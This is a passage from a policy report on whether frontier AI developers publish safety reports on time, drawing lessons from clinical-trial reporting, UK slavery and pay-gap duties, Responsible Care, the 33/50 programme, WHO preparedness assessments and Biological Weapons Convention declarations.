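| Work of similar difficulty that helps sales | Also late or incomplete | On time |
| A critic points out the gap | The company fixes it or explains what it lacks | The company disputes or rewrites the duty |
| Internal records | Staff asked for people or time that the company couldn't provide | Managers had a report, or could have had one, and put it off |

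Google had benchmark results ready to advertise Gemini 2.5 Pro on release day and had, by its own account, finished its safety tests, so it very likely could have published at least a short safety report that day. xAI took at least six weeks to publish a model card for Grok 4 in 2025, before SB 53 applied, but published one for Grok 4.6 on the day of release in 2026. This is what we would expect if xAI could have published on time all along and now had a legal reason to do so. But xAI had also had another year to practise, so the change also fits the time lag that Chayes and Chayes describe.

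The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides better evidence because it covers more companies. In 2024 it asked developers for reports, and they published a good deal of new information without any threat of a fine. They had evidently been able to disclose it before, and they weren't determined to hide it, since a request was enough to get it. The most likely explanation is that disclosure was a low priority, which doesn't fit well under either heading. The staff who would write a report may have no time, but only because their managers gave them other work.

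The hardest evidence to get is inside the companies. An auditor or a court could look for an early draft of a late system card, a request for more staff, or a message proposing to publish after launch. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may reveal similar records about OpenAI's monitoring, though not necessarily about its reports.

From January 2027, New York's law will set a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and larger fines for repeated violations. The shorter deadline should cause more late reports if companies struggle to investigate in time, while the larger fines should cause fewer if companies have been delaying by choice. Because both change at once, the total number of late reports won't show whether the cause is a lack of capacity or a lack of effort. The state would learn more by recording when each developer discovered the incident, when it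 had a draft ready and when it sent the report. If a finished draft sat unsent for two days, a lack of capacity is probably not the reason.

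## What other reporting duties on companies and researchers show

California's SB 53 has been in force for about a year, and only a handful of companies must publish the full release reports it requires. That is too little evidence to show whether reminders, public lists or fines would get more reports published on time. Other reporting duties have been in force for longer and apply to many more organisations.

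| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Can an outsider tell that one is due? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clinical trial results | Thousands of companies, universities and agencies | One year after a trial's main measurements end | Usually, from a public registry | Over $10,000 a day, never imposed |
| UK modern slavery statements | Companies with turnover of at least £36 million | The end of each financial year | With difficulty | Court order |
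| UK gender pay gap reports | Employers with at least 250 staff | A fixed date each year | Mostly | Court order, then a fine |
| Responsible Care (US chemical industry) | 130 to 160 companies in the 1990s | Membership, with a yearly self-assessment | Yes, but the assessment goes to the trade association | Expulsion, not used in the 1990s |
| 33/50 programme (US) | About 1,300 companies | Targets for 1992 and 1995 | Yes, the law already made emissions public | None |
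| California's release reports for AI models | A handful of large developers, with a basic version for others | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Often not | Up to $1 million per violation |

Filing reports and changing how a company works are separate outcomes, and either might happen without the other. Most of the evidence on clinical trials and slavery statements is about filing, while the evidence on the chemical industry is mainly about emissions.

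### Clinical trial results

If researchers publish only the trials that went well, doctors will overestimate how well treatments work. Since 2007, American law has therefore required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. A sponsor is the company, university or agency that initiates and controls a trial. Results are due within one year of the *primary completion date*, when the last participant makes the final visit needed to measure the trial's main outcomes.

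For the first ten years, people disagreed about which trials the law covered, and early studies of compliance wrongly included trials that did not have to report results. A regulation that took effect in 2017 tied each of the law's conditions to particular fields in the registry, so a computer program can now work out which trials must report results and by when.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, wrote a program to check whether trials had reported their results as the law requires. On 16 September 2019 the registry held 316,342 trials. They excluded 294,817 that the rules didn't cover, 16,650 that weren't due yet and 666 whose sponsors had permission to delay. Of the remaining 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9 percent) had reported on time and 964 had reported late, for a total of 63.8 percent. The other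 1,523 had no results. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 days past the one-year deadline.

After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of universities and hospitals of reporting on time. Sponsors with the most registered trials had almost twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4 percent reported on time. The advantage of companies and large sponsors seems to come from routine. An organisation that runs hundreds of trials can employ someone to watch the deadlines, while a hospital doctor running one trial may never have filed a result before. But overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, which is harder to explain by inexperience.

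The Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), which enforces the duty, reported that 29.6 percent of the studies very likely to be covered had no results. That is lower than the 36.2 percent in DeVito and colleagues' count, but it doesn't show that reporting improved. The FDA used its own method to decide which studies were covered, and campaigners had put the share at 23 percent in January 2024. The share can also fall without sponsors becoming more punctual, because they keep filing late results for old trials. None of these newer figures gives the share of trials that met the deadline.

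### What reminders, trackers and notices changed

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Two lawyers who advise sponsors gave a gentler explanation in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), saying that sponsors may not know about the duty to report results, may be thinking about a journal article instead, or may forget the deadline during a huge project. A reminder ought to help sponsors that forgot, but do little about those hiding bad results.

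Maruani and colleagues tested whether email reminders lead to more reporting of overdue clinical trial results. They randomly chose 190 of 379 overdue trials and emailed the people responsible, mentioning the legal duty and the possible penalties. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* reports that six months later, 24 percent of the trials in the emailed group had posted results, compared with 14 percent of the others. One extra set of results for about every ten trials emailed is a good result for so little effort, but about three-quarters of the trials in that group still had no results. The emails came from researchers, and a letter from a regulator might have worked better.

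The FDA's own letters seem to work better. The agency first sends a *pre-notice*, which asks a sponsor to fix the problem within 30 days. Reshma Ramachandran and colleagues obtained 57 pre-notices about missing results, sent between 2013 and April 2021, and found that the median time to submission was 22 days (Craven, 2021, *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*). The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines found that more than 90 percent of the sponsors complied (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*).

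The 90 percent isn't comparable with the 24 percent from the experiment, because the FDA chose whom to write to and had no control group. But when a long-silent sponsor files three weeks after a letter from its regulator, the letter is the obvious explanation. The speed also suggests that many of these sponsors could have filed earlier. Curtin and colleagues found that sponsors complied faster when the FDA wrote sooner, though they had only 32 cases, and the FDA might have written sooner about trials that were easier to fix.

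The main weakness is that the FDA sends so few letters. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026) counts 232 pre-notices since 2013, or about 18 a year. At that rate, the FDA would need more than 80 years to write about the 1,523 trials that had no results in 2019. The letters can also be very late. Morgan Lewis' *ClinicalTrials.gov recent action may signal increased attention from FDA on trial data* (2025) describes a trial whose results were normally due in December 2020, a year after it finished its main measurements. The FDA wrote to the sponsor in September 2023. In March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

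If a sponsor ignores a pre-notice, the FDA can send a formal notice of noncompliance and then impose a fine. It sent the first formal notice in April 2021 and had sent eight by 2026, but has never fined anyone. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019. UAEM petitioned the agency to start imposing fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to make its pre-notices public. Because sponsors don't expect to be fined, the poor compliance figures don't show how they would respond if the FDA did impose fines.

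Public exposure has a mixed record. DeVito and colleagues run FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. The site allows 30 extra days for the registry to process results, according to *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. The team made its method public in February 2018, but the share of trials reporting on time stopped rising that July. More recently, UAEM used the tracker's data to press 39 sponsors with poor records. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports an average improvement of 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026, but it had no comparison group.

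European institutions improved more noticeably, but they faced several kinds of pressure at once. Campaigners publicised a similar tracker there, and in January 2019 a House of Commons committee told British universities to comply by that summer (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022, *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*). *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* credits the legal duty, the tracker and media attention together for better reporting on the European register. That seems right, so nobody can say how much the tracker would have achieved alone.

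AI developers have more in common with the sponsors that reported best than with the hospital doctor. They have money, and the larger ones release models often enough for reporting to become routine. They are also few enough that a regulator could write to each late developer the day after it missed its deadline. But if a 22-day delay was typical even after a letter, the regulator would have to send the letter on release day for it to be of much use to a model's first users.

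Anyone can check whether a clinical trial report is late, because the sponsor registers the trial and gives an expected completion date long before it has results. The law judges sponsors by what they entered in the registry, even if the entry is wrong or out of date. Late reports are harder to detect in California, because the state has no public list of models in training and each large developer sets its own threshold for a "substantial" modification. European law requires a notice when a model crosses the computing threshold. This notice is closer to trial registration, and could serve the same purpose if the Commission published its list of models promptly.

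Trial results also stay useful for much longer than AI safety reports. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so results that arrive three years late can still prevent harm. A late AI report can be nearly useless because the developer may have already retired the model. xAI retired its original Grok 4 identifier about ten months after releasing the model, when a regulator as slow as the FDA would still have been years away from sending its first letter.

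The content of reports is also easier to standardise in medicine, where the registry has set tables for results. DeVito and colleagues checked whether sponsors had submitted results and didn't assess the quality of those results, but they cite earlier research that found registry results to be generally good and often more complete than journal articles. A count of AI system cards would be less informative, because their contents vary so much.

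### Slavery statements and pay figures

Britain introduced two reporting duties for large organisations within a few years of each other. Employers have complied much better with one than with the other, and the duties differ in almost every respect.

The Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires a company to describe the steps it has taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its business and supply chains. The Act suggests topics, such as staff training and checks on suppliers, but doesn't require any of them. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. By contrast, regulations from 2017 on the gender pay gap require employers to publish the difference between men's and women's mean and median hourly pay, the same differences for bonuses, the shares of men and women who receive a bonus, and the proportions of men and women in each quarter of the pay scale.

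| Feature | Modern slavery statement | Gender pay gap report |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Open-ended | Fixed calculations |
| Deadline | None in the Act; guidance suggests six months after the financial year | 4 April for private employers |
| Government register | Optional, since 2021 | Compulsory from the start |
| Enforcer | The Home Secretary, who can ask a court for an order | The Equality and Human Rights Commission |
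| Information needed | Conditions at suppliers, and at their suppliers | The employer's own payroll |

In 2018 the Home Office estimated that about 60 percent of the companies covered by the UK's modern slavery reporting duty had published a statement. A year later, an independent review commissioned by the government estimated that more than a third were failing to comply. Both estimates are rough, partly because nobody had a complete list of the companies that had to publish a statement.

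More than 10,000 employers met the pay duty's first deadline in April 2018 and about 1,500 missed it, so roughly 87 percent filed on time. The commission wrote to the late employers, and that August it announced that every employer it believed to be covered had reported. The fairest comparison is between the shares that reported at all, about 60 percent for slavery statements and close to 100 percent for pay. The pay figure depends on the commission having identified every covered employer.

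Any of the differences in the table could help explain this gap. A finance department can produce the pay figures from records it already has, but finding forced labour several suppliers away is hard even for a company that tries. The fixed date gives journalists a story each year, and they can use the register to check which employers are missing. An employer that receives a letter from the commission also knows that the regulator has noticed its failure to comply.

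One event partly isolates the effect of enforcement. In March 2020, less than two weeks before the deadline for private employers, the government suspended enforcement of the pay reporting duty because of the pandemic. The calculations, deadline and register stayed the same, but only about half of employers reported that year. The threat of enforcement therefore probably matters, though the low figure overstates its effect, because offices were closing and the government had effectively told employers they needn't report. The other differences changed together or not at all, so the effects of a fixed date, a register and a simple calculation can't be separated in the same way.

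High filing rates also don't guarantee accurate reports. Journalists found implausible numbers among the first pay reports, including employers that claimed a gap of exactly zero on both the mean and the median. Because the calculations are fixed, readers can recognise an implausible figure much more easily than a false statement about "working closely with suppliers".

There is better evidence that the duty to report gender pay gaps changed conduct. Jack Blundell and other economists compared employers just above the 250-employee threshold with those just below it, which had no duty to report. They found that the pay gap narrowed at the larger employers, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Some supporters of the duty had presumably hoped that women's pay would rise faster instead. The filing figures for slavery statements do not show whether fewer people were working under coercion.

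California's release report for AI models has features of both duties. It has a clear deadline, like the pay report, but its most important contents are summaries that the company words for itself, like a slavery statement. A state could make the report more like the pay duty by adding a short form with fixed entries:

- the dates on which the safety tests began and ended
- the score and margin of error on each dangerous-capability test
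- how long outside testers had the model before release
- whether the tested version is the one the public can use

A standard form would make missing entries obvious and let readers compare companies. But the formula for a median pay gap still works after eight years, while a fixed list of AI tests might be out of date within a year. Tests can stop distinguishing between models, as OpenAI's version of the virology test seems to have done for o1 and o3. The state could keep the entries on dates and access for years and revise the list of tests much more often.

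Economists also couldn't repeat the study of Britain's pay-reporting threshold with AI developers. Britain has thousands of employers with slightly more or slightly fewer than 250 staff. SB 53's full duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and there may be no frontier developers close enough to that threshold to compare.

### Responsible Care

Like the first AI commitments, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began as a response to public distrust. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish between one chemical company and another, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones.

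The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members had to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. The codes required companies to have certain processes but set no emissions levels. For example, a company had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes", but it chose its own target and could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent failure to comply, but it hadn't done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*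 (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the programme.

King and Lenox could use federally required reports instead of these self-assessments. Federal law already required factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, whether or not their company had joined Responsible Care. Companies compiled these reports themselves too. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so the researchers could see what happened before and after the programme began.

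A pound of arsenic is more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so they first weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

*weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released × toxicity weight)*

They took the weights from the government's thresholds for reporting accidental spills, which are one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and calculated

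*relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions*

Suppose two plants employ the same number of people to make the same product, and such plants normally release 100 units. One that releases 130 scores +30 and one that releases 80 scores −20. (King and Lenox converted the scores to a standard scale and averaged them across each company's plants.)

The companies that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, and they polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. A simple comparison of emissions would therefore have made the programme look harmful even if it had no effect. King and Lenox instead compared rates of improvement, adjusting for each company's size, visibility, focus on chemicals and starting level of pollution. They found that members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This is surprising because dirtier companies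 generally improved faster, and members started out dirtier.

These adjustments may have missed lasting differences between members and other companies. Members might have measured their emissions more carefully, for example, which would make them look dirtier. To allow for this, King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. Membership was still associated with slower improvement, but the association was no longer statistically significant. This test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and most did neither. The study is good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed it down.

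The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have told the public that its emissions had dropped sharply since it joined Responsible Care. But King and Lenox found that non-members were improving too, and did so faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than before. They suggest that the programme might have drawn attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If that attention led those companies to improve, a comparison between members and non-members would count a benefit of the programme against it.

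Economists later compared individual plants more closely, using data up to 2001, and estimated that plants owned by members released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants owned by non-members. But in separate work they found that membership reduced accidents considerably. This fits King and Lenox's warning that members might have done better on parts of the codes that emissions data don't cover. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant as well as harm the neighbours, so the company has a stronger self-interest in following a safety code than a pollution code.

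Responsible Care became stricter. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative pointed out in response to the research that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Basta later wrote in the trade press that the mandatory compliance and auditing features were "remarkable" for an industry programme. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King has cited a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

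King and Lenox's findings stop in 1996, so they aren't evidence against the certified version of the programme. Later improvements are hard to attribute to certification, because the industry changed its codes and security rules around the same time. A certificate also shows only that a company has a working management system, and a company with such a system could still set itself a modest emissions target.

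Each AI developer sets its own standard in its safety framework, and this same feature weakened Responsible Care. Outside audits, such as those Illinois will require, would do little to strengthen a framework with weak requirements.

King and Lenox's study would be much harder to repeat for AI. They had comparable numbers from members and non-members, for the same 246 chemicals over ten years, because a separate law required both groups to report. They say such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI safety has no measure as consistent as pounds of a chemical. Serious incidents are too rare and too loosely defined to serve as one, and a test that was hard for one year's models may be easy for the next year's. With about a dozen developers, a statistical comparison would be unlikely to detect even a large effect.

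King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the self-regulatory body of American nuclear plants, which one scholar judged highly successful. The institute had few members, which faced little economic competition, and it could turn to the federal nuclear regulator when a plant's owner wouldn't cooperate. On one occasion the regulator shut a plant down. There are similarly few frontier AI companies, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator can order them to stop releasing a model because their safety procedures are poor.

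### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency started the voluntary 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by the end of 1992 and by 50 percent by the end of 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. The agency could not punish those that missed the targets, but their emissions were already public, so anyone could follow their progress. The country reached the 50 percent target a year early.

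Whether the programme caused this is still disputed, partly because the agency measured progress from 1988. A company that released 100 tonnes in 1988, 75 in 1990 and 50 in 1995 would have met the target, even though half of its reduction came before the programme existed. The White House scores have a similar weakness, since they credit companies for what they did before signing.

Khanna and Damon (1999) accounted for companies choosing whether to join, and concluded that the programme cut participants' releases by roughly a quarter between 1991 and 1993. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) examined the trend before 1991 and attributed the decline to changes already under way. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) found no reduction in most industries after excluding two of the 17 chemicals, which the law was phasing out anyway because they damage the ozone layer.

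The sceptics have the stronger case on the headline figure, because a voluntary programme shouldn't get credit for reductions caused by an existing trend or a legal ban. The programme may still have had a smaller effect in some industries. Companies may also have begun cutting emissions before 1991 because the law had just made them publish the numbers, in which case publishing the data reduced emissions more than the voluntary promise did.

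The same problem arises when AI companies improve their safety reports. For example, xAI published its card for Grok 4.6 on time, which could reflect either the new law or another year of practice. A fair evaluation of a new AI reporting duty would record what each company published before the duty was announced and which other laws applied to that company. Researchers can still collect this information for New York's and Illinois's laws, which take effect in January 2027.

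Innes and Sam (2008) found that companies which joined the 33/50 programme polluted less and also faced less scrutiny from environmental regulators afterwards. Less scrutiny is a sensible reward for a company that has cut its emissions, and regulators could check the cuts against public data. The European code of practice offers AI developers a comparable benefit, since signing makes it easier for them to prove that they comply. But the AI Office has no equivalent public data, so it would need to examine the tests and records behind a signatory's reports before relaxing its scrutiny.

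## What preparedness and reporting duties on governments show

Governments have accepted similar duties towards each other. Under the International Health Regulations, states must prepare for disease outbreaks and assess their own readiness. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, they are supposed to describe their biological laboratories and defence programmes every year. States joined both agreements voluntarily, and nobody can fine them for failing to prepare or report.

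### Getting ready for outbreaks

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. The Regulations took effect in June 2007 and are legally binding. Each state must build *core capacities* to detect, assess, report and respond to outbreaks. For infectious disease, WHO divided these into eight: legislation, coordination, surveillance, response, preparedness, risk communication, human resources and laboratories.

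States had until June 2012. A state that wasn't ready could get two more years, and then another two in "exceptional circumstances" if it submitted a new plan. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015) gives the position of the 193 states that shared this timetable:

| What the state had told WHO | June 2012 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| That it had the core capacities | 42 (22%) | 64 (33%) |
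| That it needed more time | 118 (61%) | 81 (42%) |
| Neither | 33 (17%) | 48 (25%) |

The number of states that declared themselves ready rose by only 22 in almost two and a half years, though 118 had received extra time. These figures are uncertain because each state judged itself and some states that did not report to WHO may have been ready.

Deadline extensions were close to automatic. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, listed the proposed criteria for a second extension, including a written request four months ahead and a statement of the exceptional circumstances. Some states cited wars and natural disasters, while others cited the need for more time. WHO's review committee recommended granting all 81 requests, and any that arrived later, whether or not the state had attached an adequate plan. It also suggested inviting the 48 states that had not responded to ask for an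 extension if they needed one. In the same report, the committee listed states' focus on extending deadlines "rather than on an expansion of capacities" as one of the main obstacles to progress.

The committee had a reasonable case for leniency. It met during the West African Ebola epidemic, and refusing a state's request would have put it in breach without helping it build a laboratory. Many states clearly couldn't have met the deadline. In WHO's African region, 43 of 46 states had assessed their capacities by June 2012, but none had fully carried out its national plan, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Implementation of International Health Regulations (2005) in the WHO African Region* (2012). *Failure of core capacities under the WHO International Health Regulations*, a legal analysis written after COVID-19 began, reported that about two-thirds of states had still fallen short.

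### Self-grades and outside grades

After Ebola, several review panels concluded that states' self-assessments gave a poor picture of what the states could do. In February 2016 WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, which takes place only at a state's request. The state first grades itself, then a team of outside experts visits, discusses the evidence with officials and gives each indicator a level from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). WHO publishes the report. WHO recommends an evaluation every four or five years, whereas states must submit a separate self-assessment every year.

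In *Measuring Global Health Security*, Tsai and Katz compared states' grades for themselves with outsiders' grades for the first 32 states that had both. The outsiders' grades were 1 to 1.5 points lower on a five-point scale. In *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, Tsai and Turbat (2020) found a gap of the same size using evaluations of 74 states.

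The largest comparison is by Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*. They used 108 cases, from 93 states, in which a state had completed both assessments in the same year between 2016 and 2023. They matched the indicators that measured the same thing, converted each level to 20 points on a scale of 100, and calculated

*gap = self-score − external score*

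If a health ministry rates its laboratories at level 4 and the outside team rates them at level 3, the gap is 20 points. The average gap was 13 points, or about two-thirds of a level. The average fell from 20 points in 2016–17 to 8 in 2018–20 and 6 in 2022–23.

Bishowkarma and colleagues, who all work for WHO, attribute the gap between states' self-assessments and outside evaluations partly to self-reporting bias and partly to the measuring tools. A ministry may count a capacity as present because a plan for it exists, while outside evaluators apply a global standard and want to see the capacity working. The first self-assessment questionnaire didn't use five levels. WHO later rewrote both tools to overlap more and describe each level more clearly. States and evaluators disagreed most about capacities in the middle of the scale, where the descriptions leave the most room for judgment.

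Clearer definitions probably explain much of the improvement, but the prospect of a visit from evaluators may have helped too. Tsai and Turbat found that states' self-scores fell between 2016 and 2017, as the evaluations were starting. They suggest that officials had learned the evaluators' standards or were wary of being contradicted, though budget cuts could also have lowered the scores.

The evidence for the recent agreement is limited. Bishowkarma and colleagues report that 25 of 28 indicators no longer differed significantly in the latest editions, but they had only 22 evaluations for that period, so their test could easily have missed a moderate gap. The states evaluated in 2022–23 also weren't the same as those evaluated in 2016–17.

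Wealth doesn't seem to make self-grades more accurate. Tsai and Turbat found that more developed states had about three times the odds of a large gap. They had expected smaller gaps in states with stronger civil liberties, where journalists can challenge an inflated grade, but civil liberties made no significant difference once they controlled for development. In the later study, the average gap was 11 points in high-income states, 15 to 17 in middle-income states and 11.5 in low-income states.

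Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, are less concerned about self-assessment. They found that the two sets of scores were highly correlated and called them "somewhat interchangeable". But a correlation shows only that the two sets rank states in a similar order. If every state added 13 points to its true score, the correlation would be perfect and every score would be wrong. A donor could still use the inflated scores to find the weakest health systems, but they would not reliably show whether a state had met the standard.

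### The test of COVID-19

In 2016, outside experts gave the United States 82 percent of the available points for health preparedness and Bangladesh 46 percent. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, point out that the United States then recorded about four times as many COVID-19 deaths per million people as Bangladesh. Americans are older on average, which accounts for some of the difference. But Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, compared many countries and also found that external scores correlated poorly with mortality in the first months.

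Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, studied 91 countries and adjusted for differences such as age, access to health care and the strictness of lockdowns. Three months into the pandemic, countries with higher evaluation scores had more recorded COVID-19 deaths. After six and twelve months there was no clear relationship. However, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths from other infectious diseases in 2019, by roughly 3 percent for each extra percentage point. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evaluations suit small outbreaks of known diseases. Evaluators look at whether a country has laboratories and procedures, and much less at whether it could expand them quickly enough for a pandemic.

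*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) argues that these tests of the indices were unfair. A well-prepared country tests more people and so records more of its COVID-19 deaths, which makes preparation look harmful. The death toll at one date is also a crude measure of a response that lasted years. The scores also leave out political leadership and public trust, without which a good laboratory may achieve little.

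*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) tests the objection about counting with a separate preparedness ranking, the Global Health Security Index. A 10 percent higher index score was associated with 3 percent more *recorded* deaths after 300 days. It was associated with 7 percent fewer deaths after accounting for unrecorded deaths, and 10 percent fewer after also adjusting for age. The last result has borderline statistical significance and depends on estimates of unrecorded deaths, but the external evaluation scores showed a relationship in the same direction.

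The relationship between preparedness scores and death rates also depends on the date of measurement. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the two in the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores had higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

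Stoto and colleagues also argue that the scores were meant to identify gaps that a country should fill, not to predict outcomes. That describes their purpose fairly, but filling a gap has little point unless it eventually saves lives. The evidence suggests that the scores capture something useful about ordinary outbreaks and perhaps something about COVID-19, but not enough to predict which countries would cope.

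### Yearly declarations about biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons and requires them to destroy any they have (United Nations, 2025). Those duties are legally binding, but the treaty has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information each year instead, through *confidence-building measures*. These are forms covering laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

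The members originally described the forms as "politically binding". *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the members still disagree about whether this requires them to file or only encourages them to.

In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the members filed a return. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports 106 returns in 2023, 113 in 2024 (about 60 percent of the 189 members) and 101 by mid-August 2025.

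States have done better at reporting on their health capacities, which the Regulations legally require. In 2021, 184 of 196 states (94 percent) sent WHO a self-assessment. The legal duty can't fully explain this, because it was just as binding in 2014, when only 60 states reported. Ebola and COVID-19 struck between those years, and states got a new questionnaire and an online reporting system. States may also have more to gain from reporting a weak hospital laboratory, which could attract aid, than from describing their biodefence research to rivals.

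A returned form may not reveal much. It offers the options "Nothing to declare" and "Nothing new to declare", and its questions have changed little since the early 1990s. Shearer and colleagues describe long-standing doubts about how complete and accurate the returns are. The Convention has no body that summarises or analyses them, and it's unclear how much the members use them. Outsiders can't analyse most of the returns, because only 31 of the 104 that Shearer and colleagues counted for 2023 were public. CBW Events reports broad agreement that the forms contain too little information to show whether a state is complying with the treaty.

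Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and other experts from 24 countries to find out why so many states don't file. Interviewees mentioned the effort of collecting the information and uncertainty over whether filing is required. Shearer and colleagues add that officials have more urgent work and little reason to complete a form that nobody seems to read. These explanations are plausible, but 11 governments declined to take part, and a government with something to hide wouldn't have said so. Interviewees also said that compiling a return helped officials learn which laboratories their country had, whom to call there and where national law had gaps.

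Filing has become easier. States can submit returns through an online portal, and Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach in which a government starts with only the forms it has information for. Returns have risen every year since 2017, but this help may not be the cause. The pandemic drew attention to biological risks over the same period, and returns had also peaked in 2016, when a major review conference put the subject on the agenda. Partial returns count as returns, so the step-by-step approach could raise the filing rate while lowering the amount of information in each filing.

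### What carries over to AI developers

Good evidence supports having outsiders check self-ratings. Three comparisons found that states, both rich and poor, rated themselves too generously. An AI developer that decides whether its own model has crossed a danger threshold faces the same temptation, usually with more money at stake. But the gap between states' ratings and outsiders' ratings shrank as WHO clarified the levels, so some of the apparent overrating may come from vague definitions, which a regulator can clarify before audits begin. The pandemic studies also suggest that outside checks have limits. An outsider can confirm that a company has the safeguards in its framework without knowing whether they would work in an unprecedented emergency.

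The evidence that automatic extensions weaken a deadline is ambiguous. Only about one in seven of the 151 states that weren't ready in 2012 were ready by late 2014, but no comparable states faced a firm deadline, so it's unclear whether they were late because the deadline was lenient or because they were unable to meet it. WHO's procedure was weak, but it did produce a list of 81 states that admitted they were late, many with reasons and a plan. By contrast, the six signatories of the Seoul commitments that still had no framework a year after the deadline never had to request more time or explain themselves. An extension for an AI developer could be useful if the company had to publish its reasons, a new date and whatever it had finished so far.

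Helping those who lack capacity is the most intuitive of these ideas but has the weakest support. The closest thing to a test comes from the Pacific islands. Thirteen of the region's 14 states under the Regulations received direct support in assessing their capacities, and 12 of the 14 had fulfilled their requirements by June 2012. If "fulfilled" means that they were ready, they did far better than states worldwide, 22 percent of which were ready. If it also covers states that had properly requested an extension, they did about the same as everyone else, since 83 percent of states had either declared themselves ready or received an extension. Either way, almost all the Pacific states got help, so there was no unaided group to compare them with.

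It also matters who needs the help, because the largest AI developers have little in common with a poor state:

| | Poor state | Large AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What it lacks | Money, trained staff, laboratories | Proven ways to measure some dangers |
| What preparing costs it | Resources for other health needs, such as vaccination campaigns | Delay, which may let a rival get ahead |
| Who benefits | Its own people and its neighbours | Mostly people outside the company |
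| How outsiders get in | By invitation | By invitation, or because a law requires it |
| How long a rating stays useful | Perhaps several years | Sometimes only weeks |

Large developers are limited mostly by the science, so better tests, developed jointly and open to everyone, would help them more than grants or training. Templates may help smaller developers, much as simpler forms might help a small foreign ministry. Regulators may be the closest equivalent to a poor state. The European AI Office and California's emergency office have to judge reports from companies with far more money and expertise, and giving these offices more staff might improve the reports more than any help to the companies.

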